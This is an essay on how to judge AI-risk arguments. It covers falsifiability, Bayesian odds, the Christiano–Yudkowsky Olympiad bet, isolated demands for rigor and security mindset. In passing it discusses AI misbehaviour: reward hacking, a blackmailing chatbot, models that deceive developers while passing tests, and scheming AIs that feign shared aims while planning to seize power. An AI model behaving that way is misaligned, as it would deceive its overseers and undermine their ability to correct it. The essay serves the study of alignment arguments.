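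Several readers thought the whole dispute missed the danger. One said that a human who became superintelligent would also be a serious risk, since that person's preferences wouldn't match everyone else's. S.K. argued that if AIs have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as it would have been to stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. Barnett and colleagues had noted that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, and asked why morally similar AIs would be worse.

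Another reader replied that the defenders had replaced Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's preferences would be alien with the claim that any powerful being with different preferences is dangerous. The new claim may well be true, but it fits a blackmailing chatbot and a spiral-obsessed one equally well. This makes it harder to refute than the original and gives researchers less to look for.

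Correct predictions can also be too easy. One commenter denied that Yudkowsky or MIRI deserved credit for foreseeing how today's models misbehave, because researchers had seen similar failures years earlier. In a 1998 paper, researchers trained an AI to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Anyone who knew about such cases could have predicted that later AIs would exploit badly designed rewards, whether or not they expected superintelligence to kill everyone.

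Yudkowsky and Soares do sometimes count a result against their own view. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, also on the book's website, they discuss an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write flawed code and the models began to call themselves Nazis. If bad behaviours come together, good ones might too, so training a model to behave well in one respect might improve it in others. They call the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one". It made them expect relatively weak AIs to be more useful than they had thought.

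Yudkowsky and Soares don't think evidence from current models changes much for superintelligence. They doubt that whatever a model has learned to treat as goodness would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it single-mindedly, and they say a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. So their theory isn't compatible with every possible observation, but they let this evidence affect mainly what they believe about current models.

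### Predicting the end without the middle

Yudkowsky and Soares limit the evidence in this way because they divide the future into a time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and a time after. Developers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second. If AI becomes that powerful suddenly, tests on weak systems may reveal very little about strong ones.

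Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line. They compare AI with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, when AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. During that stage, they think, developers will have time to notice problems and fix them. One reader answered that a line still exists even if AI approaches it slowly, because at some point an AI will have the option of disempowering people, and developers won't have seen how that AI behaves when it does.

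The essay also gives a theoretical reason for trusting early tests. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution. People who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, predictably come to condemn it too.

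A forum commenter replied that developers choose a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, rather than each parameter, and that the measure and the rule would both easily fit into a strand of DNA. Direct access to the parameters gives developers fine control only if they know what to change. But the disagreement is useful, because the position of Barnett and colleagues' essay also predicts that researchers should usually be able to tell from the training data what a model will come to care about.

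Barnett had been asking for predictions since at least May 2024, when MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy aimed at getting governments to shut down the most dangerous AI development. Commenting on it, he put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80 per cent without a global pause. He thought anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the disaster. Yudkowsky's answer was that end points are easier to predict than the steps on the way, which Barnett called a cop-out.

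Other readers defended the answer with examples. A physicist watching one radioactive atom with a half-life of a minute can't predict when it will decay, but can be almost certain it will decay within an hour. A person playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but knows it will win. Barnett agreed that such cases exist, but said that chemists and physicists have good evidence about where their systems end up, while he had seen no similar evidence about AI. The chess example also assumes that humanity and AI are playing a game that only one can win, which Barnett also doubted.

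A different commenter had a better rule for which predictions to demand. People who know how something will end can usually make some predictions about the middle, though not every prediction a sceptic might ask for. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will appear in the sky next week. Similarly, a physicist who can't say when the atom will decay can still predict that about half of a large sample will have decayed after a minute.

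Someone who took the danger seriously argued that AI might be an exception. His example was the claim that an AI that pursues almost any goal hard enough will kill everyone. To test this, researchers could put an AI in a simulated world, give it various goals and see whether the simulated people survive. But in a simple world, they could write an exact formula for "everyone is dead" and penalise the AI whenever it holds. They would then find plenty of safe goals, even if nobody could find one in the real world. In a simulation complicated enough to rule out tricks like this, researchers couldn't work out the answer or build an AI capable enough to show it.

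If he is right, the claim could be true of the real world and still fail every test anyone can run. He concluded only that the lack of good tests shouldn't lead people to lower or raise their estimate of the danger. Barnett, who started with a fairly low estimate, could accept this conclusion and keep that estimate.

### What "unfalsifiable" means

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, told Barnett that he was misusing the idea of falsifiability. Barnett didn't direct his own criticism at Kokotajlo, who had often published detailed predictions for the next several years. The two met to talk about it, and Kokotajlo then posted a summary of his position.

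Kokotajlo thinks falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Theories are falsifiable relative to each other if people expect to find evidence that would shift their belief from one towards the other. If MIRI's theory and a more hopeful theory predict the same things until it is too late to act, the hopeful theory is for now just as unfalsifiable as MIRI's, and a critic who rejects only MIRI's is relying on a prior.

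He also found the complaint unfair given how the debate had gone. As he told it, MIRI had claimed that human-level AI was coming and that it would kill everyone, and everyone else had denied both claims. As evidence built up, the others accepted the first claim, then said that the second was unfalsifiable, so nobody should believe it.

Martin Randall, another commenter, replied that the relation isn't symmetric. If Jesus returns tomorrow, someone who believed he would never return is wrong, but if he doesn't, someone who believes he will return could still be right. Randall was using the ordinary definition, on which a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and he said Barnett had used the word the same way.

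Kokotajlo answered that each uneventful day is slight evidence against the belief, and that enough of them would add up. That is true, but it can take a very long time. If the believer gives each day, say, a one-in-a-million chance, a thousand uneventful years would multiply the odds in favour of the belief by about 0.7. A single appearance would settle the matter. Kokotajlo also pointed out that physicists can't strictly contradict the leading theories of cosmology, because almost any sequence of experiences has some tiny probability under those theories.

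Randall's more useful point was that a theory can avoid being wrong by allowing more outcomes than its rivals do. If one theory implies that the sky is green, another that it isn't, and a third that it may be either, the third can't be wrong about the sky. Randall found something similar in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which implied that an AI could make money and be charismatic. He thought such predictions had aged very well, but a charmless chatbot in 2025 wouldn't have refuted the idea that an AI *can* be charming.

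Both men wanted to know who was making risky predictions. Kokotajlo said that fortune tellers and pundits avoid forecasts that differ from what their listeners already expect, and that people should trust them less for it. He thought MIRI did better on this than the average intellectual, but worse than some others who work on AI risk.

### The arithmetic of a prediction

A calculation helps to show where Kokotajlo and Randall are both right. All the numbers in it are invented.

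Suppose a critic says that every alignment scheme faces a certain obstacle, and a researcher thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the obstacle is real. Her odds are 1 to 3. The critic names a result that an experiment should produce, with probability 0.8 if the obstacle is real and 0.2 if it isn't. To find her new odds, she multiplies the old ones by the likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | real) / P(result | not real)

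If the result appears, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and her odds become 4 to 3. If it doesn't appear, she uses the probabilities of its absence instead.

| What the experiment shows | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the obstacle is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted result | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| No such result | 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 | 1 to 12 | 8% |
| Something equally likely either way | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

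The last row describes an objection that fits everything.

The critic can't propose a test that might raise the researcher's confidence to 57 per cent without risking a fall to 8 per cent. Nobody can know in advance that an experiment will make them more confident. Before the experiment, the researcher should expect the result with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, which is 0.35. The average of her two possible conclusions, weighted by 0.35 and 0.65, is the 25 per cent she started with.

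One of Barnett's supporters used this rule against people who said that MIRI's theory made no predictions yet. MIRI's researchers had apparently become more confident over the years. If their observations had made them more confident, different observations would have made them less confident, so the theory had been falsifiable all along.

One reply was that a mathematician can learn something by thinking, without observing anything new. The other came from a pessimist who listed observations that had influenced him, including years of seeing other people put their hopes in visibly flawed alignment proposals. He was willing to make predictions based on these, such as that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could fail, but its likelihood ratio is probably modest, because the optimistic view of Barnett and his colleagues doesn't require a clear theory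 either. They expect developers to make AI safer by repeated testing, as happened with cars and planes.

The rule also applies to Harms. He thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He says tests find plenty of misbehaviour, but that he wouldn't believe the models were aligned even if tests found none. Someone with a strong prior can consistently hold that position. But if clean results would hardly lower his confidence that the models are misaligned, then bad results shouldn't raise it much, unless he had thought them unlikely. He can't treat the misbehaviour as important support for his view and also say he would think nearly the same without it.

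Randall's point requires comparing both critics with a third person. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A specific critic gives 90 per cent to one of them and divides the rest equally among the other nine. A vague critic gives 10 per cent to each, and so does a bystander who has no idea what will happen. If the specific critic's favoured outcome occurs, the evidence supports her over the bystander by nine to one, and if any other outcome occurs, it supports the bystander over her by the same ratio. No outcome supports the vague critic over the bystander, or the bystander over the vague critic.

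Kokotajlo is right that the evidence can shift belief toward either critic. But the vague critic gains credibility relative to the specific one only when her risky prediction fails, and he never does better than a person who knows nothing.

Researchers also need to compare schemes, and an objection can be informative without helping them do that. Suppose they thought schemes A and B each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, and a sound objection raises both figures to 90 per cent. They have learned that the problem is harder than they thought, but they have no more reason than before to choose A over B.

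Suppose an objection raises the estimated chance of failure from 50 to 90 per cent for each of two schemes, A and B. If they share the obstacle and always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works drops from 50 to 10 per cent. If they fail independently, it drops from 75 to 19 per cent. In either case, researchers have a good reason to look for a scheme C that the objection doesn't cover. A vague objection can't justify raising the estimate, because that requires evidence or an argument that could have turned out otherwise.

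### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

It is hard to find a prediction on which two well-informed people differ. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions in 2021, and Christiano tried to find some too. One prediction Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded their forecasts early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent.

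It happened in July 2025, at the last Olympiad that counted. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a forum discussion, includes OpenAI's announcement that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Google published its own result two days after that announcement. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had the same score and had also failed only on the sixth problem.

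Yudkowsky had made the better forecast, and the likelihood ratio in his favour was at least 0.16 / 0.08, or 2. Christiano had agreed in advance that this would be worth one "bit" of credit, which is equivalent because each bit doubles the odds. A reader who had trusted the two men equally on such questions should now give Yudkowsky about a 67 per cent chance of having the better model. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, and that reader's estimate would have fallen only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

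The update is small because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. One commenter said at the time that the bet would be much better if Yudkowsky could find an outcome that he thought was well over 50 per cent likely and Christiano thought was less likely. If Yudkowsky had said 80 per cent against Christiano's 8, the medal would have multiplied the odds of Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by ten.

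Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the IMO result revealed little new ability to anyone who had been following the field. Two months earlier, a Google model had solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad, and someone who had already adjusted to that shouldn't count the same progress again in July. This doesn't change the score between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both made their forecasts more than three years before the result.

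The bet was about how fast AI would improve. Christiano had said a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which doubles the odds. But a model can solve five Olympiad problems whether its drives are human, alien or exactly what its developers intended, so the medal is almost no evidence about whether alignment schemes will work.

People have had less success betting on the danger itself. A commenter on MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 complained that an attempt to arrange a bet with Soares had failed, and called the Olympiad bet weak and unrelated to the risk. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, disputed the account. Such bets are also impractical because a pessimist can't collect winnings after a catastrophe. In comments on the Mechanize essay, two forum users discussed a way around this in which the optimist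 would pay the pessimist $1,000 immediately, and the pessimist would pay back about twice as much, adjusted for stock market growth, if the world was carrying on as usual at the end of 2034.

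## Whether critics and defenders are held to the same standard

Barnett asked MIRI for a new prediction about the years before the catastrophe it expects. MIRI could have asked him for the same thing, because a forecast that AI will probably turn out well is also about the future. A demand for predictions or for a concrete story of failure can be reasonable in itself but unfair if the person making it exempts their own side.

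The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "isolated demand for rigor" for a strict standard that someone applies to one claim but not to rival claims of the same kind.

### Heraclitus the cattle thief

Alexander's essay, *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), starts from a joke by the philosopher John Perry. The ancient philosopher Heraclitus supposedly thought that nobody can step in the same river twice. Perry imagines Heraclitus buying an ox, and another man claiming an equal right to it because it has changed since the sale and is no longer the ox Heraclitus paid for. Perry expects Heraclitus to find a practical notion of sameness very quickly.

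Alexander imagines Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus explains that identity doesn't exist, so the cow can't belong to anyone. Yet he puts his takings in a bank and expects the banker to return them to the same Heraclitus. He uses his theory only when he wants other people's cows. Alexander thinks Heraclitus could live by it honestly, either by giving up possessions or by carrying on like everyone else and taking his losses more calmly.

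Alexander also imagines a Science Czar who judges research on the minimum wage. One team finds that it helps the economy, with a p-value below 0.05, which means that if the minimum wage did nothing, chance would produce a result this strong less than one time in twenty. The Czar calls this threshold shoddy and asks for 0.01. Five years later the team meets it, and he asks for a randomised trial. Every country in the world splits itself in half for a decade, and the trial supports the team's finding, but the Czar wonders whether other teams ran similar trials and never published them. He then declares the debate over when somebody reports a slight, statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction at six restaurants in Ohio.

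Each of the Czar's requests to the first team was sensible. Someone who saw only those requests would think him admirably careful, and would learn otherwise only by seeing how he treated the six restaurants. Alexander accepts strictness when it is applied evenly. He doesn't fault the statistician Cosma Shalizi for doubting the mathematics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as hard on everything else.

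Showing that a critic holds one alignment scheme to a stricter standard than others doesn't refute the critic's argument. The scheme may still have the flaw the critic describes.

### Applying the demand to everything

Alexander's idea can be turned into a procedure:

1. Write the demand as a general rule that doesn't mention the scheme under attack.
2. Apply the rule to the rival scheme, to carrying on as at present, and to the objection itself.
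3. See whether anything survives.

If the scheme fails the critic's rule and its rival passes, the critic has found a real difference between them. If every option fails, the rule can't help anyone choose, though someone who believes it could consistently reject them all. Alexander suggests checking a statistical argument for the truth of the Gospels in a similar way, by trying it on Mormonism, which he calls "the control group for Christianity".

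Suppose a company trains its models from human feedback and wants something safer. It is considering debate and a method that reads a model's internal workings. A critic who favours the second method says the company should reject debate because nobody has proved that it keeps a model honest in all circumstances.

The general rule is that nobody should use a training method without a proof that it keeps models honest in all circumstances. Debate and human feedback both fail this test, and so does the critic's preferred method, since nobody has proved that its readings will always be correct. The rule requires only proofs of safety, so the objection itself doesn't strictly need a proof. But if the critic broadens the rule to forbid any unproved belief about how a model will behave in new circumstances, it also forbids the belief that debate will fail.

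The rule excludes every option except training no models. Someone who wants to stop frontier AI development, as MIRI does, can therefore apply it consistently. But this critic wanted the company to choose a particular method, and the rule gives no reason to prefer that method.

The critic can do better with a weaker rule. For example, the company might reject any method that rewards a model equally for honesty and for telling its judges what they would believe. Human feedback breaks this rule, and debate may too if the judge can be fooled. A method that reads the model's internals could satisfy it. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues supports a rule of this kind, so the company now has a reason to treat the methods differently.

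Defenders also demand rigor from critics that they don't apply to their own claims. For example, a defender might answer every objection by saying, "Show me a model trained this way that deceives its developers, and I'll take you seriously," without ever having explained why the scheme should work.

The general rule here is to ignore any claim about how a trained model will behave until someone has demonstrated it. This excludes the objection, but it also excludes the claim that the scheme will keep a much more capable model honest, because nobody has trained such a model yet. If the defender chose this scheme over a rival because of an untested argument, the rule excludes that argument too. It also protects whatever the company is doing now from any objection that hasn't been demonstrated.

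The lack of a demonstration may also mean very little, because a human simulator would pass every test that people can check. The defender could fairly demand a demonstration if the objection implied that present models should already misbehave visibly. Otherwise the critic and the defender both have to rely on arguments, and the defender hasn't offered one.

### Five grades of caution

Two people can apply different standards without either noticing. In the comments on *My research methodology*, where Christiano asks for concrete failure stories, one reader sorted attitudes to alignment schemes into five grades.

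| Grade | What it takes to satisfy the person |
|---|---|
| Naive | Someone can tell a story about how the scheme works. |
| Typical case | People have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome. |
| Worst case | People have tried hard and can't think of any plausible way it could fail. |
| Ordinary paranoia | People have tried hard and can't think of any logically and physically possible way it could fail. |
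| Security mindset | The scheme passes the previous grade, and someone has also written out an argument that it won't fail, from fairly concrete premises that each seem highly likely to be true. |

The reader expected many AI companies to settle for the naive grade and thought the better ones, with big and respected safety teams, would reach the typical case. To the reader, Christiano's method seemed to belong at the worst case and MIRI's at security mindset, though Christiano also seemed to show some security mindset.

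Suppose a builder and a critic agree that a scheme has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and that one particular failure has a chance of one in a thousand. The builder judges the scheme at the typical-case grade and passes it. The critic judges it at the ordinary-paranoia grade and rejects it because of that one failure. Each may think the other unreasonable, even though they agree on the facts.

Agreeing on the name of a grade may not be enough. The reader pointed out that the worst case turns into ordinary paranoia if people count almost anything as plausible, and into the typical case if they count very little. Christiano replied that he saw a spectrum and didn't need a firm line. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. He saw security mindset as a further stopping point, and expected experiments to take over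 from theory as researchers got closer to it.

One person can also hold two schemes to different standards. A researcher who knows their own scheme well may be satisfied with a story about how it works, then dismiss a rival because of a remote possibility. This is an isolated demand for rigor, but to the researcher it probably feels like understanding one scheme better than the other.

It helps if people state the standard they are applying. *Success without dignity* sketches how developers might get through the arrival of very powerful AI, and admits at once that the sketch "won't have security mindset, to say the least". It offers things that could work and grants that anyone can easily name ways for them to fail, so a critic who only names one adds nothing. To disagree, the critic would have to argue that the failure is likely, or that a typical-case standard is too low when the stakes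 are this high.

### What is missing from the evidence?

Philosophers and security experts give different accounts of when it is fair to ask more of one side. The philosopher J. L. Austin discussed the question in "Other Minds" (1946), using the example of identifying a goldfinch.

Suppose someone says there is a goldfinch nearby and, when a friend asks how they know, points to its red head. The friend objects that this isn't enough, because woodpeckers have red heads too. Austin thinks this is a fair objection. *Enough is Enough* (Longworth, 2016) quotes him as saying that a person who calls the evidence insufficient must have in mind "some more or less definite lack". He thinks it is silly, even outrageous, to keep objecting if they can't specify one when pressed.

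According to Oxford University Press' *J. L. Austin, "Other Minds," and the goldfinch*, philosophers like to keep questioning the birdwatcher anyway, asking how he knows that seeing is a way of knowing, or that this isn't a dream, until he has no answer left. Austin replied that enough "doesn't mean everything", and in particular doesn't mean enough to show that the goldfinch isn't stuffed.

Critics who claim that a sufficiently smart AI "can do absolutely whatever" fail Austin's test, because they don't say what evidence is missing. The human simulator objection passes, since its proponents point out that nothing in the training data favours the honest reporter. Austin also asks for less than Christiano does. A critic who says, "You have tested this model only on questions whose answers you can check," has identified a specific gap in the evidence, and so passes Austin's test without a counterexample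 or a story about what the model will do.

Longworth compares Austin with another philosopher, J. M. Hinton, who thought doubt and belief should meet the same standard. A person who sets a high bar for saying that something is known also sets a low bar for saying that it might be false. By that standard, a critic who won't call an alignment scheme safe without overwhelming evidence, but accepts on no evidence that it might be dangerous, is rigorous about only the first claim.

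But people can fail to find a reason for doubt when one exists. Longworth discusses Adam Leite's argument about dreams that feel exactly like waking life. Leite concludes that people may dismiss the possibility that they are in such a dream as groundless, because nobody could ever have a reason to think so. Longworth objects that failing to recognise a reason might only reflect the limits of the person looking. Developers who applied Leite's reasoning to AI could dismiss the possibility that a model was deceiving them perfectly, because they would never notice anything wrong with it.

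Longworth therefore reads Austin as describing a necessary condition for knowledge. A person who knows something must be able to deal with specific objections, but dealing with all of them doesn't guarantee that they know it. Similarly, once a builder has answered every specific objection, a critic who just repeats "That's not enough" deserves no further reply, but this doesn't show that the scheme is safe enough to use.

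### When the designer owes the argument

Computer security traditionally places the burden of proof on the designer. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky explains this through a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional.

Coral first explains why passing many tests can mean little. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the program won't receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But an intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one on purpose. Coral says the danger comes from anything that selects for the strange cases, whether or not it is cleverer than the programmer.

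This is a good reason to treat two programs differently. The general rule would be to distrust a clean test record whenever something will be searching for the failures. That rule applies to every program but requires more of a program connected to the internet, so Coral isn't being selectively strict.

The main example is a file of passwords. A programmer with what Coral calls ordinary paranoia imagines an attacker reading the file and hides it in a specially protected place. Amber suggests encrypting it, but then the computer has to keep the decryption key somewhere, and an attacker might steal it too. She agrees that hiding seven keys would be silly, because an attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly and will get the others the same way.

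Someone with security mindset would rather not assume that nobody can read the password file, so they store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but can't easily turn back into one. An attacker who reads the file still can't log in. Coral would also protect the file, in case somebody secretly knows how to break the hash.

Coral holds that a system's security depends on a story about why it is safe, and that the story should use as few assumptions as possible, though two true assumptions are better than one false one. Simple arithmetic supports her preference for fewer assumptions. If a safety argument has ten independent premises, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With only two such premises, it is about 90 per cent. Each premise can therefore meet the security-mindset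 standard while the argument as a whole is still rather weak.

An objector can use this standard without having an attack in mind. Some companies used to send emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received their misdirected mail, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful engineer could have objected beforehand, without knowing what might arrive, because the companies were relying on an assumption they didn't need.

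Yudkowsky reports making a similar objection about AI. He was discussing how to measure an AI's rate of improvement so that it couldn't do too much thinking overnight without people involved. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that the designer shouldn't have to guess, and he offered a design that didn't depend on that assumption. The system could suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, which would work equally well whether the improvement took a millisecond or a month.

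Yudkowsky and Austin are closer than they first appear. Coral says that much of her skill is hard to put into words, which could easily become an excuse for objections nobody can examine. But in each example she can point to the assumption that bothers her, and Austin would accept that as a definite lack. They differ more over a designer whose only defence is that nobody has broken the system yet. Austin would let the designer's claim stand until somebody had a specific complaint, but Coral would say the designer hadn't begun, because there was no story about why the system was safe.

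Coral's standard can also become an isolated demand for rigor. Every scheme rests on some assumption, and she concedes that hashing doesn't make a system absolutely secure, since a user may choose "password" as a password. The standard is most useful when somebody knows a design that needs fewer assumptions. If nobody does, the objector has still pointed out an assumption for the builder to study, but hasn't shown that another scheme would be better.

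The system's novelty also matters. In Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that a smart, ordinarily paranoid person might manage a very simple internet-connected system by looking up the usual precautions and using software that others have checked. She calls a system "serious business" when it is so novel that its builders have to invent their own precautions.

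Christiano's readers had a similar argument about bridges. One said that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Someone replied that this depends on people knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent for AI. A third reader suggested that bridges fell down quite often before engineers had thousands of examples to learn from. A bridge designer can ask a critic for a specific fault because that experience already supports the design. The builder of a new alignment scheme has much less evidence, and so needs to give more of an argument.

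### Doubts that nobody can specify

The philosopher Kyle Stanford defends a kind of doubt that Austin seems to rule out. His book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is about whether people should believe what the best scientific theories imply about things nobody can observe.

Evidence often fits more than one explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are also aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, or something else, such as bullying or neglect at home, may cause both. A researcher can list these explanations and try to distinguish between them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford worries about explanations nobody has thought of. According to Votsis's review of Stanford's book, the argument is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that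 the available evidence confirmed about as well as the theories they accepted. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

He can't point to a definite lack in any particular theory, but the record of what earlier scientists missed is evidence for his doubt. If he is right, a critic of alignment schemes could argue in the same way. Researchers have often believed in a scheme until somebody thought of a counterexample, so the latest scheme probably has one that nobody has thought of yet.

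The strength of this argument depends on which failures the critic counts. Frost-Arnold argues in *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?* that Stanford can't use some of the most impressive historical cases. These include discarded theories whose eventual successors people had already thought of, because those scientists chose wrongly among known alternatives rather than missing one. They also include theories that scientists accepted for reasons other than eliminating the alternatives.

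Most of the 197 proposals in ARC's alignment contest are weak evidence of undiscovered flaws, because ARC already knew the objections to them. The prize-winning proposals are better evidence because ARC had to come up with new objections to them, though it wasn't always sure those objections worked.

Iterated amplification is also a poor example of an undiscovered flaw, because Christiano knew of possible problems and was too hopeful about solving them. He says he thought until mid-2017 that something like it might work without too many big changes. But he thinks he could always tell a story about how it might fail, except perhaps briefly while writing up one version.

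Stanford's argument also applies to the objection. Critics who think no scheme can work may have overlooked a solution, just as builders overlook counterexamples. Christiano says the problem seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and that he went from feeling rather hopeless to seeing one possible way forward after another. He calls his optimism a "soup" of intuitions and doesn't treat it as proof. Still, past solutions that nobody foresaw are some reason for hope, in the same way that unforeseen failures are some reason for doubt.

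An objector with no counterexample can use Stanford's argument to make people less confident in alignment schemes generally, but would need a record of schemes that survived serious scrutiny and later failed for reasons nobody had considered. Such a record would give developers reason to keep monitoring a scheme after answering every known objection, but no reason to reject it in favour of another with a similar history.

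### What security proofs leave out

Cryptographers have very demanding standards of proof. Wei Dai, another reader of Christiano's post, asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before letting an AI become superintelligent, and what he would do if such proofs weren't feasible or nobody could be very confident in the proofs' definitions and assumptions.

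Christiano answered that cryptographic proofs prove less than the question seemed to assume. As he understood it, people in the field don't expect a security proof to rule out every possible attack. A proof is based on a simplified model of the system and the attacker, and applies only to attacks that fit the model. He had written several proofs that ruled out large classes of attack without trying to cover them all. He thought that, given a description of almost any practical system with a supposed security proof, an outsider with a theoretical background, such as himself, could soon find possible attacks that the proof didn't rule out.

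He suggested trying this on SSH, a widely used method of logging in securely to a distant computer. A paper had given a theoretical model of SSH, and he proposed comparing it with a modern implementation. He listed four possibilities:

- The proof has no important weakness.
- People already know of one.
- An interested outsider could find one with moderate effort.
- An expert could find one with a lot of effort.

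Christiano guessed that people already knew of a weakness. If they didn't, he thought an outsider could probably find one, and that nobody had bothered because researchers can't publish a weakness without an actual attack. He had only skimmed the paper, so this was more a guess about how the field works than a finding about SSH.

If he is right, a critic can't cite cryptography to demand that an alignment scheme be proven safe against every attack, because cryptographers don't meet that standard. The same fact limits what a defender can claim. A proof that a scheme is safe would cover only the dangers in its model, and an objector without a counterexample could still ask what the model omits. For instance, a proof about a system's answers might leave out how long the system takes to give them. Pointing out that omission would satisfy Austin even if nobody knew how to exploit the delay.

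Christiano also questioned how far the comparison with security extends to AI. A cryptographer has to assume that an attacker exists, but he thought alignment is more about not creating an adversary, and he wasn't sure that the same rules apply. This weakens any argument that builders must meet Coral's standard simply because security engineers do, although her arithmetic about premises doesn't depend on an attacker existing.

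He didn't want to use an untested scheme anywhere failure would be catastrophic. He would want researchers to prove whatever key properties they could and demonstrate how the system might fail if the main assumptions were wrong. He would also want them to make the training procedure as bad as they could while keeping the conditions that the safety argument relies on, and then test the resulting model extensively. A builder who followed this plan would look for counterexamples as well as waiting for critics to supply them.

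Christiano and Dai didn't settle how much pessimism the history of cryptography justifies. Christiano expected that when practical systems failed, theorists had usually already described the possible attack and other people hadn't cared enough to prevent it. He said he might become more pessimistic after working through concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. An objector without a counterexample to a particular scheme could look for such cases, starting with systems that had a security proof and checking whether anyone had thought of the successful attack beforehand.

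## Whether the objection also condemns things that work

A critic can hold every alignment scheme to the same standard and still have a bad argument. One way to check the argument is to apply it, unchanged, to something that already works. Suppose someone in 1900 says that aeroplanes will never fly because they are heavier than air. Birds are also heavier than air, and they fly, so the argument is missing a premise. Perhaps the speaker meant that no engine could produce enough lift for its weight. Birds don't contradict that claim, and an engineer can test it.

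An objection can fail this test and still have a true conclusion. Many early aeroplanes failed to fly, but not because they were heavier than air.

### Most possible bridges fall down

Many arguments for expecting AI to go badly rely on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes the general pattern. If something comes from a space with many more Xs than Ys, people should expect an X unless they have a strong reason to expect a Y. For example, a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival, so the AI will probably have one that isn't. This objection applies to every alignment scheme, because every scheme has to pick from the same space of goals.

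Readers tested an argument of this kind under Christiano's post on his methodology. Christiano had called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange way to fail. One reader found this bizarre, arguing that an AI that optimises hard for almost anything will end up egregiously misaligned by default. The reply was that most possible bridges would fall down, although finished ones reliably stand. Counting designs doesn't predict what engineers will build, because engineers don't pick designs at random.

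The reader who brought up bridges still thought AI was dangerous, for specific technical reasons that he compared to a giant crack in a load-bearing pillar. Knowing that most designs collapse is useful to someone who had never realised that a bridge could fall, but everyone else should worry about the crack.

The reply that nobody yet knows how to design the AI equivalent of a standing bridge is a good one, because it supplies the missing premise. The argument now claims that most designs are bad and that nobody knows how to pick out a good one, so real bridges no longer contradict it. But it depends mainly on the second claim, which a builder can attack directly by producing a design. Christiano preferred a comparison with insecure software, which programmers write by default, in some sense, though he still thinks somebody made an avoidable mistake when it fails.

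### Networks that should have failed to generalise

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used the same test on a more precise argument in early 2024. Their AI Optimists essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to seize power later. Carlsmith had written a long report on scheming, and in one argument he considers, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since it will behave well in training to further that goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

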